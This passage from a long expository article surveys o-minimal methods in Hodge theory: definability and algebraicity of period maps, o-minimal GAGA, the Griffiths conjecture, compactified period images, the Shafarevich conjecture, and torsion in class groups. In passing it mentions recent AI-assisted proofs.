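$$\tilde\varphi(z)=\exp(zN)\,\psi(t),$$

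where $\psi$ is holomorphic on the whole disc, including $t=0$, with values in $\check D$. Some power of $N$ is zero, so $\exp(zN)$ is a polynomial in $z$. In the example $\exp(zN)$ is the translation $\tau\mapsto\tau+2z$ and $\psi(0)\approx0.883\,i$.

Every $t$ in the punctured disc corresponds to a $z$ with $0\leq\operatorname{Re}z<1$. There

$$z=\frac{\arg t}{2\pi}-\frac{i\ln|t|}{2\pi},$$

which involves only a real logarithm and a bounded angle. So $z$ is definable in $\mathbb{R}_{\mathrm{an,exp}}$ as a function of $t$. On a slightly smaller disc $\psi$ is a restricted analytic function, and $\tilde\varphi$ is therefore definable on the strip.

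It remains to compose with the quotient map $D\to\Gamma\backslash D$. This map is definable on each Siegel set but not on all of $D$, so the composite could fail to be definable if $\tilde\varphi$ passed through infinitely many Siegel sets as it approached the missing point. This does not happen in the Legendre family, because $\tau$ goes straight up in a strip of bounded width.

In general, one must control the lengths of lattice vectors. For an elliptic curve, if the lattice $\mathbb{Z}+\mathbb{Z}\tau$ is scaled so that its cells have area 1, the squared lengths of the basis vectors for small positive $t$ are $1/\operatorname{Im}\tau$ and $\operatorname{Im}\tau$. At $t=10^{-6}$ they are about 0.19 and 5.3, and as $t$ shrinks they change like powers of $|\ln t|$. Schmid's $SL_2$-orbit theorem shows that lengths always grow or shrink like such powers, with exponents determined by $N$. Schmid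 deduced from this that a single Siegel set contains the image of the strip for one punctured disc.

For several punctured discs, Green, Griffiths, Laza and Robles showed that one Siegel set may not be enough. Bakker and colleagues proved that finitely many Siegel sets always suffice, which completes the proof of definability. They restrict the period map to curves, where Schmid's theorem applies, and combine the results with length estimates of Eduardo Cattani, Aroldo Kaplan, Schmid and Masaki Kashiwara. This avoids the much harder $SL_2$-orbit theorem in several variables.

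### When a definable analytic set is algebraic

A closed analytic subset of $\mathbb{C}^n$ is a closed set that, near each of its points, is the set of common zeros of finitely many holomorphic functions. Peterzil and Starchenko proved that such a set is algebraic if it is also definable in some o-minimal structure, a theorem also used in the proof of Ax–Schanuel.

The graph of $w=z^2$ satisfies all the conditions. With $z=x+iy$ and $w=u+iv$, it is the set where $u=x^2-y^2$ and $v=2xy$, so it is semialgebraic. The graph of $w=e^z$ is closed and analytic but not algebraic, so by the theorem it is not definable. Over the strip $0\leq\operatorname{Im}z\leq2\pi$, the graph is definable and still closed, but it is no longer analytic because it is a surface with a boundary. Over the open strip $0<\operatorname{Im}z<2\pi$, it is analytic and definable but not closed.

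There is a short proof for the graph of a function $f$ that is holomorphic on all of $\mathbb{C}$. Suppose the graph is definable and $f$ is not constant. For each $c$, the solutions of $f(z)=c$ are isolated and form a definable set, so there are finitely many. But by a theorem of Émile Picard, if $f$ were not a polynomial, it would take every value infinitely often, with at most one exception. So $f$ is a polynomial.

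The general argument uses volumes. The volume of an analytic set $Z$ of dimension $d$ is the sum of the volumes of its projections to the coordinate planes of dimension $d$, counted with multiplicity. If $Z$ is definable, a single number bounds all these multiplicities, so the volume of $Z$ in a ball of radius $R$ is at most a constant times $R^{2d}$. Wilhelm Stoll proved that a closed analytic set whose volume grows no faster than this is algebraic. For the graph of $z^2$, the area in a ball of radius $R$ is at most $3\pi R^2$. For the graph of $e^z$, it grows like $\tfrac23R^3$, because the number of logarithms of a typical value $w$ within distance $R$ of 0 increases with $R$.

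Peterzil and Starchenko worked more generally, in o-minimal structures whose underlying field need not be the real numbers. Power series are not generally available there, so, as Pila recounts, they rebuilt complex analysis using winding numbers. The theorem also holds with any quasi-projective variety in place of $\mathbb{C}^n$. If $\Gamma\backslash D$ is a Shimura variety, applying the theorem to the graph of a period map recovers Armand Borel's 1972 theorem that such a period map is algebraic.

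### Hodge loci

A Hodge class on $X$ is a class in $H^{2p}(X,\mathbb{Q})$ that lies in $H^{p,p}$. Every subvariety of codimension $p$ gives one. The Hodge locus of a family is the part of the base where the varieties, or their powers, have more Hodge classes than a typical member does.

Consider the surfaces $E_s\times E_t$, with both curves in the Legendre family. For most pairs $(s,t)$ the Hodge classes in degree 2 form a space of dimension 2, which the curves $E_s\times\{0\}$ and $\{0\}\times E_t$ generate. If there is an isogeny from $E_s$ to $E_t$, its graph is another curve on the surface and gives a new class. In terms of periods, this happens when

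$$\tau(s)=\frac{a\,\tau(t)+b}{c\,\tau(t)+d}$$

for whole numbers $a,b,c,d$ with $ad-bc>0$. The equation looks transcendental in $s$ and $t$, yet its solutions form algebraic curves, the preimages of the modular curves in $\mathcal{A}_1\times\mathcal{A}_1$. The Hodge locus is therefore a union of countably many algebraic curves.

Cattani, Deligne and Kaplan proved in 1995 that every Hodge locus is a countable union of algebraic subvarieties. The Hodge conjecture, which says that all Hodge classes come from subvarieties, would imply this, since subvarieties come in countably many algebraic families. Their proof does not assume the conjecture, and mathematicians regard the theorem as some of the best evidence for it. The original proof used the $SL_2$-orbit theorem in several variables to find explicit equations for the locus near the missing points.

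Definability gives a shorter proof. The Hodge structures with an extra Hodge class of a given type form the image in $\Gamma\backslash D$ of a smaller quotient $\Gamma'\backslash D'$. Martin Orr had shown that finitely many translates of a Siegel set for the larger group contain any given Siegel set for the smaller one. Bakker and colleagues deduce from this that the map $\Gamma'\backslash D'\to\Gamma\backslash D$ is definable, so its image is definable too. The preimage of this image under the period map is closed, analytic and definable in $S$, so it is algebraic by Peterzil and Starchenko's theorem. The argument applies to one type of class at a time. The whole Hodge locus may have infinitely many components, as for $E_s\times E_t$, and then it is not definable.

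If the family is defined by equations with algebraic coefficients, the components of its Hodge locus are expected to be as well. Pila lists this as open. Proving it for components that are single points would prove it in general.

### GAGA without compactness

Wei-Liang Chow proved that every closed analytic subset of projective space is algebraic. In 1956, Serre extended this result from subsets to coherent sheaves. A coherent sheaf on a variety is a collection of modules whose elements are functions or more general sections, and which can be described near each point by finitely many generators and relations. Examples are the sections of a vector bundle and the functions that vanish on a given subvariety. Serre proved that every analytic coherent sheaf on a projective variety comes from exactly one algebraic one, and that every analytic map between such sheaves is algebraic. His theorem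 is known as GAGA, after the French title of his paper.

All this fails on non-compact varieties. Multiplication by $e^z$ is an analytic map from the sheaf of functions on $\mathbb{C}$ to itself, but it is not algebraic. The functions on $\mathbb{C}$ that vanish at every integer form an analytic coherent sheaf that is also not algebraic. The Fields Institute's *Algebraicity in Hodge Theory, and an o-minimal GAGA* points out that a non-compact complex space can have two different algebraic structures, whereas a compact one has at most one. Serre found that $\mathbb{C}^\times\times\mathbb{C}^\times$ is analytically isomorphic to an algebraic group whose only algebraic functions are constants.

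The GAGA theorem of Bakker and colleagues assumes definability instead of compactness. A definable coherent sheaf uses only definable open sets, definable holomorphic functions and finite coverings, so finitely many sets of generators and relations describe the whole sheaf. This rules out the sheaf of functions that vanish at all whole numbers. As with algebraic sheaves, every increasing chain of coherent subsheaves also stops growing after finitely many steps. This fails for analytic sheaves on $\mathbb{C}$, where the functions that vanish at all whole numbers from $n$ onwards, for $n=1,2,3,\dots$, form a chain that never stops growing.

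Let $X$ be an algebraic variety, not necessarily compact. By the theorem, definable maps between algebraic coherent sheaves on $X$ are algebraic, and so is every definable coherent subsheaf or quotient of an algebraic sheaf. To see why, suppose that $\mathcal{E}$ is a definable subsheaf of an algebraic vector bundle $F$. Over most of $X$, $\mathcal{E}$ is a sub-bundle of some rank $r$, so it gives an $r$-dimensional subspace of each fibre of $F$. All such subspaces form an algebraic variety over $X$, and $\mathcal{E}$ gives a definable analytic map to it from this part of $X$. By Peterzil and Starchenko's theorem, the graph of this map is algebraic. By the same theorem, the points where $\mathcal{E}$ is not a sub-bundle form an algebraic set. This set has smaller dimension, so we can treat it by induction.

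This theorem, unlike Serre's, does not make every definable sheaf algebraic. A counterexample is the line bundle on $\mathbb{C}^\times$ whose sections are functions that get multiplied by $e^{-2\pi}$ when continued once around 0. The bundle is definable because finitely many overlapping sectors cover $\mathbb{C}^\times$. Every algebraic line bundle on $\mathbb{C}^\times$ is trivial, meaning that it has a section without zeros that generates all others. Analytically, the function $q^i=e^{i\log q}$ is such a section. But its real part on the positive real axis is $\cos(\ln q)$, which has infinitely many zeros near 0, so the function is not definable. No other generating section is definable either, so the bundle is not algebraic.

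### From definable images to algebraic ones

Another theorem of Griffiths shows that the period map becomes proper once we add to $S$ the missing points around which the monodromy is finite. Its image $Y$ is then a closed, analytic and definable subset of $\Gamma\backslash D$. Peterzil and Starchenko's theorem does not apply directly to $Y$, because it requires a surrounding algebraic variety, so the algebraic structure on $Y$ has to come from $S$.

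Bakker and colleagues prove that the image $Y$ of any proper definable analytic map from an algebraic variety $X$ to a definable analytic space $\mathcal{S}$ is algebraic. They first replace $X$ by a variety whose points represent the fibres of the map, which makes $X\to Y$ one-to-one over most of $Y$. The new map collapses a subvariety $W$ of $X$ onto a smaller set $Z$ in $Y$, and $Z$ is algebraic by induction on dimension.

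Whether $Y$ itself is algebraic depends on how $Z$ sits inside it, which can be studied through the thickenings of $Z$. The thickening of order $k$ has the same points as $Z$, but its functions also record Taylor expansions up to order $k$ in the directions that leave $Z$. Michael Artin had shown that if the map from every thickening of $W$ to the corresponding thickening of $Z$ is algebraic, then so are $Y$ and the map $X\to Y$. Functions on a thickening of $Z$ pull back to functions on the corresponding thickening of $W$, which is algebraic. Bakker and colleagues use this to compare the functions on the thickening of $Z$ with an algebraic sheaf on $Z$, and their GAGA theorem then shows that the thickenings of $Z$ needed for Artin's theorem are algebraic.

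Definability is essential for thickenings, which the original question does not mention. Let $S$ be a modular curve with enough level structure to be smooth, and thicken it to first order by adding a variable $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon^2=0$. A map from the thickened curve to $S$ that is the identity on $S$ amounts to a vector field on $S$. Choose a nonzero algebraic vector field and multiply it by $e^j$, where $j$ is the $j$-invariant. The resulting map is analytic and satisfies transversality, but it is not algebraic. This does not contradict the theorem, because the map is not definable.

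### The Griffiths bundle

Artin's theorem produces an algebraic space, a slightly more general object than a variety. For example, blowing up the projective plane at ten general points of a smooth cubic curve and then collapsing the cubic to a point gives an algebraic space that is not a projective variety. If it were projective, it would contain a curve that avoids the collapsed point. That curve would come from a plane curve that meets the cubic only at the ten points, which would force a relation between those points in the group law of the cubic, but general points satisfy no such relation.

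To show that $Y$ is quasi-projective, one therefore needs a line bundle on it that is ample, meaning that the sections of some power of it embed $Y$ in a projective space. Griffiths proposed the bundle

$$L=\bigotimes_p\det F^p,$$

where $\det$ denotes the highest exterior power. For elliptic curves, $L$ is the line bundle whose fibre at each curve is $H^{1,0}$. The sections of its $n$-th power include the modular forms of weight $n$. The function $j$ is the quotient $E_4^3/\Delta$ of two modular forms of weight 12, so the map $\tau\mapsto(E_4^3:\Delta)$ embeds $\mathcal{A}_1$ in the projective line. Pila notes that Griffiths stated his conjecture under the heading "Existence of automorphic forms", which are the analogue of modular forms on other domains.

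The polarisation gives a metric on $L$. For elliptic curves, the squared length of the form $dz$ on $\mathbb{C}/(\mathbb{Z}+\mathbb{Z}\tau)$ is the area $\operatorname{Im}\tau$. Up to a constant factor, the curvature of the metric is $1/(4(\operatorname{Im}\tau)^2)$, which is positive everywhere. For a general period domain, the curvature is positive in the directions that transversality allows.

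If $Y$ were a compact manifold, positive curvature would make $L$ ample, by a theorem of Kunihiko Kodaira. But $Y$ is often neither compact nor smooth, so Bakker and colleagues work on a smooth variety $X$ that maps onto $Y$, and extend $L$ to a smooth compactification $\bar X$. Schmid's estimates show that the metric has only mild singularities at the boundary, so $L$ has non-negative degree on every curve in $\bar X$. If $X$ and $Y$ have the same dimension, the number of independent sections of $L^n$ grows as fast as the dimension allows, because the integral that controls this growth involves only the curvature on $X$.

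These sections are defined on $\bar X$, so one has to determine which of them come from $Y$. Bakker and colleagues show that it is enough to check this on a thickening of the set where $X\to Y$ is not an isomorphism, and this set again has smaller dimension. They conclude that $L$ is ample on $Y$. The sections that vanish at the boundary, which correspond to cusp forms, are enough to embed $Y$ in projective space. The paper appeared in *Inventiones Mathematicae* in 2023.

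One consequence is that any moduli space with a period map with finite fibres is quasi-projective. Eckart Viehweg had proved such results for varieties whose canonical bundle satisfies a positivity condition, which the new theorem does not require. The theorem applies, for instance, to moduli spaces of complete intersections, which are varieties of codimension $r$ defined by $r$ equations. It also applies to moduli spaces of varieties covered by rational curves, as long as Hodge structures detect the varieties' deformations.

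### Mixed period maps

Varieties that are singular or not compact have mixed Hodge structures, which combine several ordinary ones of different weights. For example, gluing the points 1 and $t$ of $\mathbb{C}^\times$ together gives a curve with a loop around 0 and a loop that runs from 1 to $t$. The integrals of $dz/z$ over these loops are $2\pi i$ and $\log t$. The two pieces of the mixed Hodge structure have weights 0 and 2, and neither varies with $t$. Only the way they are combined varies, and it is given by the number $t$ itself.

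In *Definability of mixed period maps*, Bakker, Brunebarbe and colleagues proved that mixed period maps are also definable in $\mathbb{R}_{\mathrm{an,exp}}$ if they satisfy a standard boundary condition called admissibility. All families of algebraic varieties satisfy this condition, possibly after removing a smaller subvariety from the base. It follows that mixed Hodge loci are algebraic, which Patrick Brosnan, Gregory Pearlstein and Christian Schnell had already shown by other means.

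In *Quasiprojectivity of images of mixed period maps*, Bakker, Brunebarbe and Tsimerman extended Griffiths' conjecture to the mixed case, showing that the closure of the image of an admissible mixed period map is quasi-projective. The theorem for ordinary period maps covers the separate pieces, so the new work is in handling how they fit together. If the weights of the pieces differ by 2 or more, the parameters for fitting them together form a space close to an affine variety, such as $\mathbb{C}^\times$ in the example. If the weights differ by 1, the parameters lie in a compact complex torus. For example, when the point 0 of an elliptic curve is glued to another point $P$, the parameter is $P$ itself. On these tori the ample bundle comes from theta functions.

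### The Hodge conjecture at the end of 2026

The Hodge conjecture states that every Hodge class on a smooth projective variety is a rational linear combination of classes of subvarieties. Solomon Lefschetz proved it for classes of degree 2 in the 1920s. So on $E_s\times E_t$ every Hodge class comes from curves, including the extra classes that appear when the two elliptic curves are isogenous.

Abelian varieties with CM are a natural test of the Hodge conjecture, since their many symmetries allow many Hodge classes. If products of degree-2 Hodge classes gave all Hodge classes on abelian varieties, the conjecture for them would follow from Lefschetz's theorem. In the 1960s David Mumford found a four-dimensional CM abelian variety with Hodge classes that do not come from such products. Cao recounts in *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture* that John Tate told Weil of the example in 1965 and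 Weil saw that it belonged to a larger family. If an imaginary quadratic field acts on an abelian variety of dimension $2n$, and acts through each of its two complex embeddings on $n$ of the $2n$ complex directions, then there is a two-dimensional space of Hodge classes in degree $2n$. These are now called Weil classes, and the construction does not produce subvarieties that represent them.

Eyal Markman proved the Hodge conjecture for all abelian varieties of dimension 4 in 2025. *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture* (2026) then proved it for all powers of abelian fourfolds with CM. In dimension 6, *McMullen's Curve, the Weil Locus, and the Hodge Conjecture for Abelian Sixfolds* (2026) described the conjecture in March as still open for the Weil classes in one family, even at the family's CM points.

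An OpenAI preprint has since proved the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties of every dimension. James Milne proved in 1999 that this case implies the Tate conjecture, an analogue of the Hodge conjecture, for all abelian varieties over finite fields. The Russian newspaper Век's *Математики не всегда понимают доказательства, которые находит ИИ* (2026) used the preprint in late November as its main example of an AI proof that mathematicians struggle to follow.

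It does not settle the conjecture for abelian varieties without CM, although CM points are dense in $\mathcal{A}_g$. If a Hodge class persists throughout a family and comes from a subvariety at one CM point, nobody knows in general whether it must come from subvarieties at the other points. In September, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that OpenAI was close to settling the full conjecture. In November, Pila still treated it as open.

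## Compactified period images and the Shafarevich conjecture

The images of period maps are quasi-projective, but most of them are not compact. In the August 2025 preprint *Baily–Borel compactifications of period images and the b-semiampleness conjecture*, Bakker, Stefano Filipazzi, Mirko Mauri and Tsimerman compactify them in a canonical way. They use the same method to prove the b-semiampleness conjecture, which concerns fibrations that algebraic geometers use to classify varieties.

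### The cusps of a modular curve

The space $\mathcal{A}_1$ is a complex line with coordinate $j$, so adding the point $j=\infty$ makes it compact. The base of the Legendre family becomes compact when one adds the three points $t=0,1,\infty$. In general, if a group has finite index in the group of integer matrices acting on $\mathbb{H}$, the quotient of $\mathbb{H}$ by it becomes a projective curve once one adds finitely many points, called cusps. The elliptic curves degenerate at the cusps. At $t=0$, for instance, the Legendre equation becomes $y^2=x^2(x-1)$, a curve that crosses itself.

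Modular forms extend to the cusps. As $\operatorname{Im}\tau$ grows, $E_4$ tends to 1 and $\Delta$ to 0, so $(E_4^3:\Delta)$ tends to $(1:0)$, which is the point $j=\infty$. The modular forms that embed $\mathcal{A}_1$ in the projective line therefore also embed its compactification.

Ichirō Satake found which points to add to $\mathcal{A}_g$ to compactify it, and in 1966 Walter Baily and Armand Borel constructed a projective compactification of this kind for every Shimura variety. For the three-dimensional $\mathcal{A}_2$, it adds only a copy of $\mathcal{A}_1$ and one further point. A family of curves of genus 2 can degenerate to an elliptic curve $E$ with two of its points, $0$ and $P$, glued together. A smooth compactification of $\mathcal{A}_2$ contains a whole surface of such limits, with one point for each pair $(E,P)$ up to isomorphism. But the Griffiths bundle $L$ on this surface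 depends only on $E$, so it has degree 0 on each curve where $E$ is fixed and $P$ varies, and sections of its powers cannot separate the points of such a curve. The Baily–Borel compactification therefore collapses each of these curves to a point, which is why the surface becomes only a copy of $\mathcal{A}_1$.

Griffiths expected general period images to have a similar compactification, to which $L$ extends as an ample bundle. Baily and Borel had built their compactification with modular forms defined on the whole symmetric domain, but a general period domain has no such supply of forms.

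### Compactifying other period images

Let $X$ be a smooth variety that maps onto a period image $Y$, and let $\bar X$ be a smooth compactification of $X$ to which $L$ extends. $L$ was already known to have non-negative degree on every curve in $\bar X$. One needs the stronger property that $L$ is semiample, meaning that the sections of some positive power of $L$ have no common zero. These sections then define a map from $\bar X$ to a projective space that contracts exactly the curves on which $L$ has degree 0.

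Non-negative degree is not enough for this. Gluing the points $0$ and $\infty$ of the projective line gives a curve with one loop. To get a line bundle of degree 0 on this curve, take the trivial bundle on the line and glue its fibres at the two points through multiplication by a non-zero number $\lambda$. Its sections are the constants $c$ with $c=\lambda c$. If $\lambda=2$, no positive power of the bundle has a non-zero section, whereas if $\lambda$ is a root of unity, some positive power is trivial.

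For the Griffiths bundle, $\lambda$ is always a root of unity. This is easiest to see when the looped curve lies in $X$ itself. If $L$ has degree 0 on the curve, the Hodge structure does not vary along it, and following the lattice once around the loop gives an integer matrix that preserves the Hodge structure and its polarisation. The matrix therefore preserves a positive definite form, and since only finitely many integer matrices do, it has finite order. Green, Griffiths and Robles proved the corresponding statement for curves in the boundary.

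To construct the compactification, Bakker and colleagues glue together points of $X$ with the same image in $Y$, and points of $\bar X$ connected by a chain of degree-0 curves. At first the quotient is only a topological space. It is a union of finitely many strata, each a period image for the part of the Hodge structure that survives the degeneration, and therefore algebraic. The proof joins the strata one at a time, starting with the largest.

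Suppose some strata already form an algebraic variety $U'$ on which $L$ is ample, and one wants to add the next stratum. Sections that vanish at the boundary of $U'$ separate the points of $U'$ but are zero on the new stratum. Periods invariant under the local monodromy give other sections that separate the points of the new stratum, but these are analytic functions defined only on a neighbourhood of it. Since they are definable, one can combine them with the sections from $U'$ to give the enlarged space a definable analytic structure. O-minimal GAGA then shows that this structure is algebraic.

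The compactification also has an extension property that Borel proved for Shimura varieties. Any analytic map from a product of punctured discs to $Y$ that lifts locally to the period domain extends over the missing points. For example, the $j$-invariant of a family of elliptic curves over a punctured disc can have a pole at the centre but not an essential singularity like that of $e^{1/t}$.

### The b-semiampleness conjecture

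The classification of varieties relies on the canonical divisor $K_V$, the zeros minus the poles of a differential form of top degree on $V$. On a curve of genus $g$, its degree is $2g-2$, which is negative for $g=0$, zero for $g=1$ and positive for $g\geq2$. In higher dimensions, mathematicians try to build every variety from pieces whose canonical divisor has one of these signs.

Suppose that a map $f:V\to B$ has fibres on which $K$ is trivial, for example elliptic curves. Then $K_V$ comes from the base, by a formula that began with Kunihiko Kodaira's work on elliptic surfaces:

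$$K_V=f^*(K_B+D_B+M_B).$$

Here $D_B$ depends on the singular fibres, and the "moduli part" $M_B$ measures how the fibres vary. The coefficients may be fractions. For elliptic curves, $12M_B$ is the preimage of a point under $j:B\to\mathbb{P}^1$.

Blowing up the nine common points of two general plane cubics $F=0$ and $G=0$ gives a surface $V$ fibred over $B=\mathbb{P}^1$ by the cubics $aF+bG=0$. Twelve of these cubics are singular, each with a single crossing, and they contribute nothing to $D_B$. The map $j$ has degree 12, so $M_B$ has degree 1. Since $K_B$ has degree $-2$, $K_B+M_B+D_B$ has degree $-1$, and $K_V$ is indeed minus a fibre.

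In this example one can represent $M_B$ by the 12 points of $B$ at which $j$ takes some typical value, each with coefficient $\tfrac1{12}$. This reduces the geometry of the surface $V$ to that of a curve with marked points. To do the same in general, one needs a positive multiple of $M_B$ whose sections have no common zero. Yuri Prokhorov and Vyacheslav Shokurov conjectured in 2009 that such a multiple exists after a suitable birational change of $B$ (the "b" stands for "birational"). The conjecture lets one transfer questions about $V$ to a base of smaller dimension while controlling the singularities, and so argue by induction.

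Earlier proofs covered fibres of dimension 1 and families of abelian varieties or K3 surfaces. The periods of all of these lie in Shimura varieties, where the classical Baily–Borel compactification is available, but that compactification is not available for quintic threefolds.

Up to a multiple, $M_B$ is the Hodge bundle, whose fibre is the line of top-degree holomorphic forms on each variety. It uses only the highest piece of the Hodge filtration, so the root-of-unity condition is no longer automatic. Bakker and colleagues derive this condition from geometry. If $M_B$ has degree 0 on every component of a looped curve in $B$, then in the simplest case the fibres over each component are all isomorphic. Going around the loop gives a birational map of a fibre to itself, which multiplies the top-degree form by $\lambda$. By known finiteness theorems, only finitely many values of $\lambda$ occur.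 For example, an automorphism of an elliptic curve $\mathbb{C}/\Lambda$ multiplies $dz$ by a root of unity of order 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6, so its twelfth power is 1.

The theorem also gives a compactification of the normalisations of the moduli spaces of polarised Calabi–Yau varieties, which have trivial canonical divisor. *On positivity of CM line bundles on the moduli space* (2026) uses it to extend results previously limited to abelian and holomorphic symplectic fibres, and describes the problem for the original, non-normalised spaces as still challenging. *Indeterminacy of period map and Griffiths heights for hypersurfaces* (2026) applies the new compactifications to moduli of hypersurfaces.

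In *Semiampleness of Hodge line bundles and b-semiampleness of the moduli part* (November 2026), Hu, Liu and Shen proved both semiampleness theorems without o-minimality. They used classical Hodge theory to show that some power of the bundle is trivial on a neighbourhood of each connected chain of degree-0 curves, which let them extend sections by induction on dimension. They used AI tools to help explore arguments and check calculations.

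Prokhorov and Shokurov also conjectured that one multiple of $M_B$ works for all fibrations of a given type. The multiple 12 works when the fibres are elliptic curves. According to *On the boundedness of elliptic Calabi-Yau 4-folds* (2026), this effective version is known for fibres of dimension 2, while two cases remain open in dimension 3.

### Shafarevich's question

O-minimality has also helped with a question about universal covers. The universal cover $\tilde X$ of a variety $X$ is the space obtained by unrolling all its loops. It is $\mathbb{C}$ for an elliptic curve $\mathbb{C}/\Lambda$, and the open unit disc, which is the same complex curve as $\mathbb{H}$, for a curve of genus at least 2. In genus 2, one can cut the curve open into an octagon, and copies of the octagon tile the disc.

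The only holomorphic functions on a compact variety are constants, but the disc has many others. If a sequence of points in the disc approaches a boundary point $b$, the function $1/(b-z)$ is unbounded on that sequence. A complex space is holomorphically convex if, for every infinite sequence of points without a limit point in the space, some holomorphic function is unbounded on the sequence. Compact spaces satisfy this trivially. According to *Reductive Shafarevich Conjecture* (2023), Igor Shafarevich asked in his textbook *Basic Algebraic Geometry* whether the universal cover of every projective variety is holomorphically convex.

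The space $\mathbb{C}^2\setminus\{0\}$ is not holomorphically convex. By a theorem of Friedrich Hartogs, every holomorphic function on it extends to the origin and so stays bounded on the sequence $(1/n,0)$. The quotient of this space by multiplication by 2 is a compact complex surface whose universal cover is $\mathbb{C}^2\setminus\{0\}$, but the surface is not projective.

When $\tilde X$ is holomorphically convex, it has a map with compact fibres to a space in which holomorphic functions separate points. For example, if $C$ is a curve of genus 2, the universal cover of $C\times\mathbb{P}^1$ is the disc times $\mathbb{P}^1$, and the map is the projection to the disc, which corresponds to the projection from $C\times\mathbb{P}^1$ to $C$. In general, the Shafarevich morphism of $X$ should contract exactly the subvarieties whose loops give only finitely many elements of the fundamental group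 $\pi_1(X)$. János Kollár and Frédéric Campana independently constructed such a map in 1993, but only up to birational changes.

### Fundamental groups made of matrices

The linear Shafarevich conjecture concerns varieties whose fundamental group is isomorphic to a group of complex $N\times N$ matrices for some $N$. Curves and abelian varieties satisfy this condition. Philippe Eyssidieux, Ludmil Katzarkov, Tony Pantev and Mohan Ramachandran proved the conjecture for smooth projective varieties in *Linear Shafarevich Conjecture* (2009, published 2012). Eyssidieux had settled the case of reductive matrix groups in 2004.

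Representing $\pi_1(X)$ by matrices helps because it connects the group with Hodge theory. If a representation is the monodromy of a variation of Hodge structure, the period map becomes a single-valued holomorphic map from $\tilde X$ to $D$. Carlos Simpson's non-abelian Hodge theory makes it possible to deform other representations towards ones of this kind. Representations over $p$-adic fields instead give holomorphic 1-forms on a branched cover of $X$. Integrating these forms produces functions on the universal cover, just as integrating $dz$ on an elliptic curve produces the unbounded function $z$ on $\mathbb{C}$.

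In *The linear Shafarevich conjecture for quasiprojective varieties and algebraicity of Shafarevich morphisms*, a preprint from August 2024, Bakker, Brunebarbe and Tsimerman extended the theorem to varieties that need not be compact. The conclusion has to change, because $\mathbb{C}^2\setminus\{0\}$ is a simply connected variety, and so its own universal cover, but is not holomorphically convex. They prove that if $X$ is normal and $\pi_1(X)$ is linear, then $\tilde X$ is a holomorphically convex space with a closed analytic subset removed. In the example, the space is $\mathbb{C}^2$ and the subset is the origin.

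The new difficulty is that the monodromy around the points missing from $X$ can have arbitrary eigenvalues, whereas for variations of Hodge structure with a lattice the eigenvalues are roots of unity. The proof shows that representations with root-of-unity eigenvalues are Zariski-dense in the relevant sets of representations. For example, on $\mathbb{C}^\times$ the equation $zf'=rf$ has the solution $z^r$, which is multiplied by $\lambda=e^{2\pi ir}$ when continued once around 0. If $r$ and $\lambda$ are both algebraic, the Gelfond–Schneider theorem implies that $r$ is rational, so $\lambda$ is a root of unity. For sets of positive dimension, the proof also uses Ax's theorem on the exponential.

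Bakker (2026) explains in *Non-abelian Hodge theory for non-proper varieties and the linear Shafarevich conjecture* that representations with unipotent monodromy around the missing points behave much as in the compact case. (Unipotent means that all eigenvalues are 1. If the eigenvalues are roots of unity, passing to a finite cover makes them all 1.) These representations again include variations of Hodge structure. Their infinitesimal deformations carry mixed Hodge structures, whose period maps supply the remaining functions on $\tilde X$.

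Bakker, Brunebarbe and Tsimerman also prove that, for $X$ normal and any complex representation of $\pi_1(X)$, there is an algebraic map $X\to Y$ that contracts exactly the subvarieties on which the monodromy is finite. They use o-minimality to construct, from a map with compact fibres, a space with one point for each connected component of each fibre. If the map is definable, the number of components per fibre is bounded, and a theorem of van den Dries on quotients shows that the space exists and is definable. They then show that it also has a definable analytic structure, which lets them apply their earlier algebraicity theorems.

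### Beyond linear groups

According to Deng's survey *Topology, Hyperbolicity, and the Shafarevich Conjecture for Complex Algebraic Varieties* (2025), the Shafarevich conjecture remains open in full generality. In a note added in 2026, Deng reports a proof of the linear case for normal compact Kähler varieties, which include all normal projective varieties. *A Real Shafarevich Conjecture for Universal Covers* (2026) proposes a version for varieties defined by real equations.

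The linearity assumption excludes some smooth projective varieties. In 1993 Domingo Toledo constructed examples whose fundamental groups contain non-trivial elements that every matrix representation sends to the identity, so Hodge theory cannot be used to detect these loops through matrices.

The Shafarevich conjecture would fail for $X$ if $X$ contained a rational curve with one crossing whose loop had infinite order in $\pi_1(X)$. The curve would lift to an infinite chain of projective lines in $\tilde X$. Every holomorphic function on $\tilde X$ is constant on each line, and hence on the whole chain. Since no compact subset of $\tilde X$ contains the chain, $\tilde X$ would not be holomorphically convex. The theorem of Eyssidieux and his co-authors rules out such a curve when $\pi_1(X)$ is linear. Nobody has ruled it out for other groups, and in 1998 Fedor Bogomolov and Katzarkov described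 surfaces that might be counterexamples, depending on the answers to open questions about infinite groups.

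## Torsion in class groups and the count of quartic fields

Tsimerman worked on the sizes of class groups and on counting number fields up to the time of the award, though the medal citation does not name this work. The question of how many elements of a class group can have trivial $n$-th power had already arisen in his 2011 work on Galois orbits.

### The ℓ-torsion conjecture

Let $K$ be a number field of degree $n$, let $D$ be the absolute value of its discriminant, and let $\ell$ be a prime. The $\ell$-torsion of the class group consists of the classes whose $\ell$-th power is trivial. Write $h_\ell(K)$ for the number of these classes. The conjecture is that for fixed $n$ and $\ell$, and for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a constant $C$ with

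$$h_\ell(K)\leq C\,D^{\varepsilon}.$$

The trivial bound on the size of the $\ell$-torsion is about $\sqrt D$. Hermann Minkowski proved that every ideal class contains an ideal of norm at most a constant times $\sqrt D$. Since there are few ideals of any given norm, the class group has at most $CD^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ elements, and its $\ell$-torsion cannot have more. By Siegel's theorem, the class group of an imaginary quadratic field is almost this large, so a better bound has to use the torsion condition. For example, the field of discriminant $-3299$ has $\sqrt D\approx57$ and 27 ideal classes, nine of which have trivial cube.

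Mathematicians have settled only the case $n=\ell=2$ for all fields of a given degree. It follows from Gauss's genus theory. If $t$ primes divide the discriminant of a quadratic field, the 2-torsion has at most $2^{t-1}$ elements. For example, the discriminant $-5460$ has five prime factors, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13, and the 2-torsion has 16 elements. The bound $2^{t-1}$ grows more slowly than any positive power of $D$, because a number with many different prime factors must be very large.

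### Bounding 2-torsion with lattices

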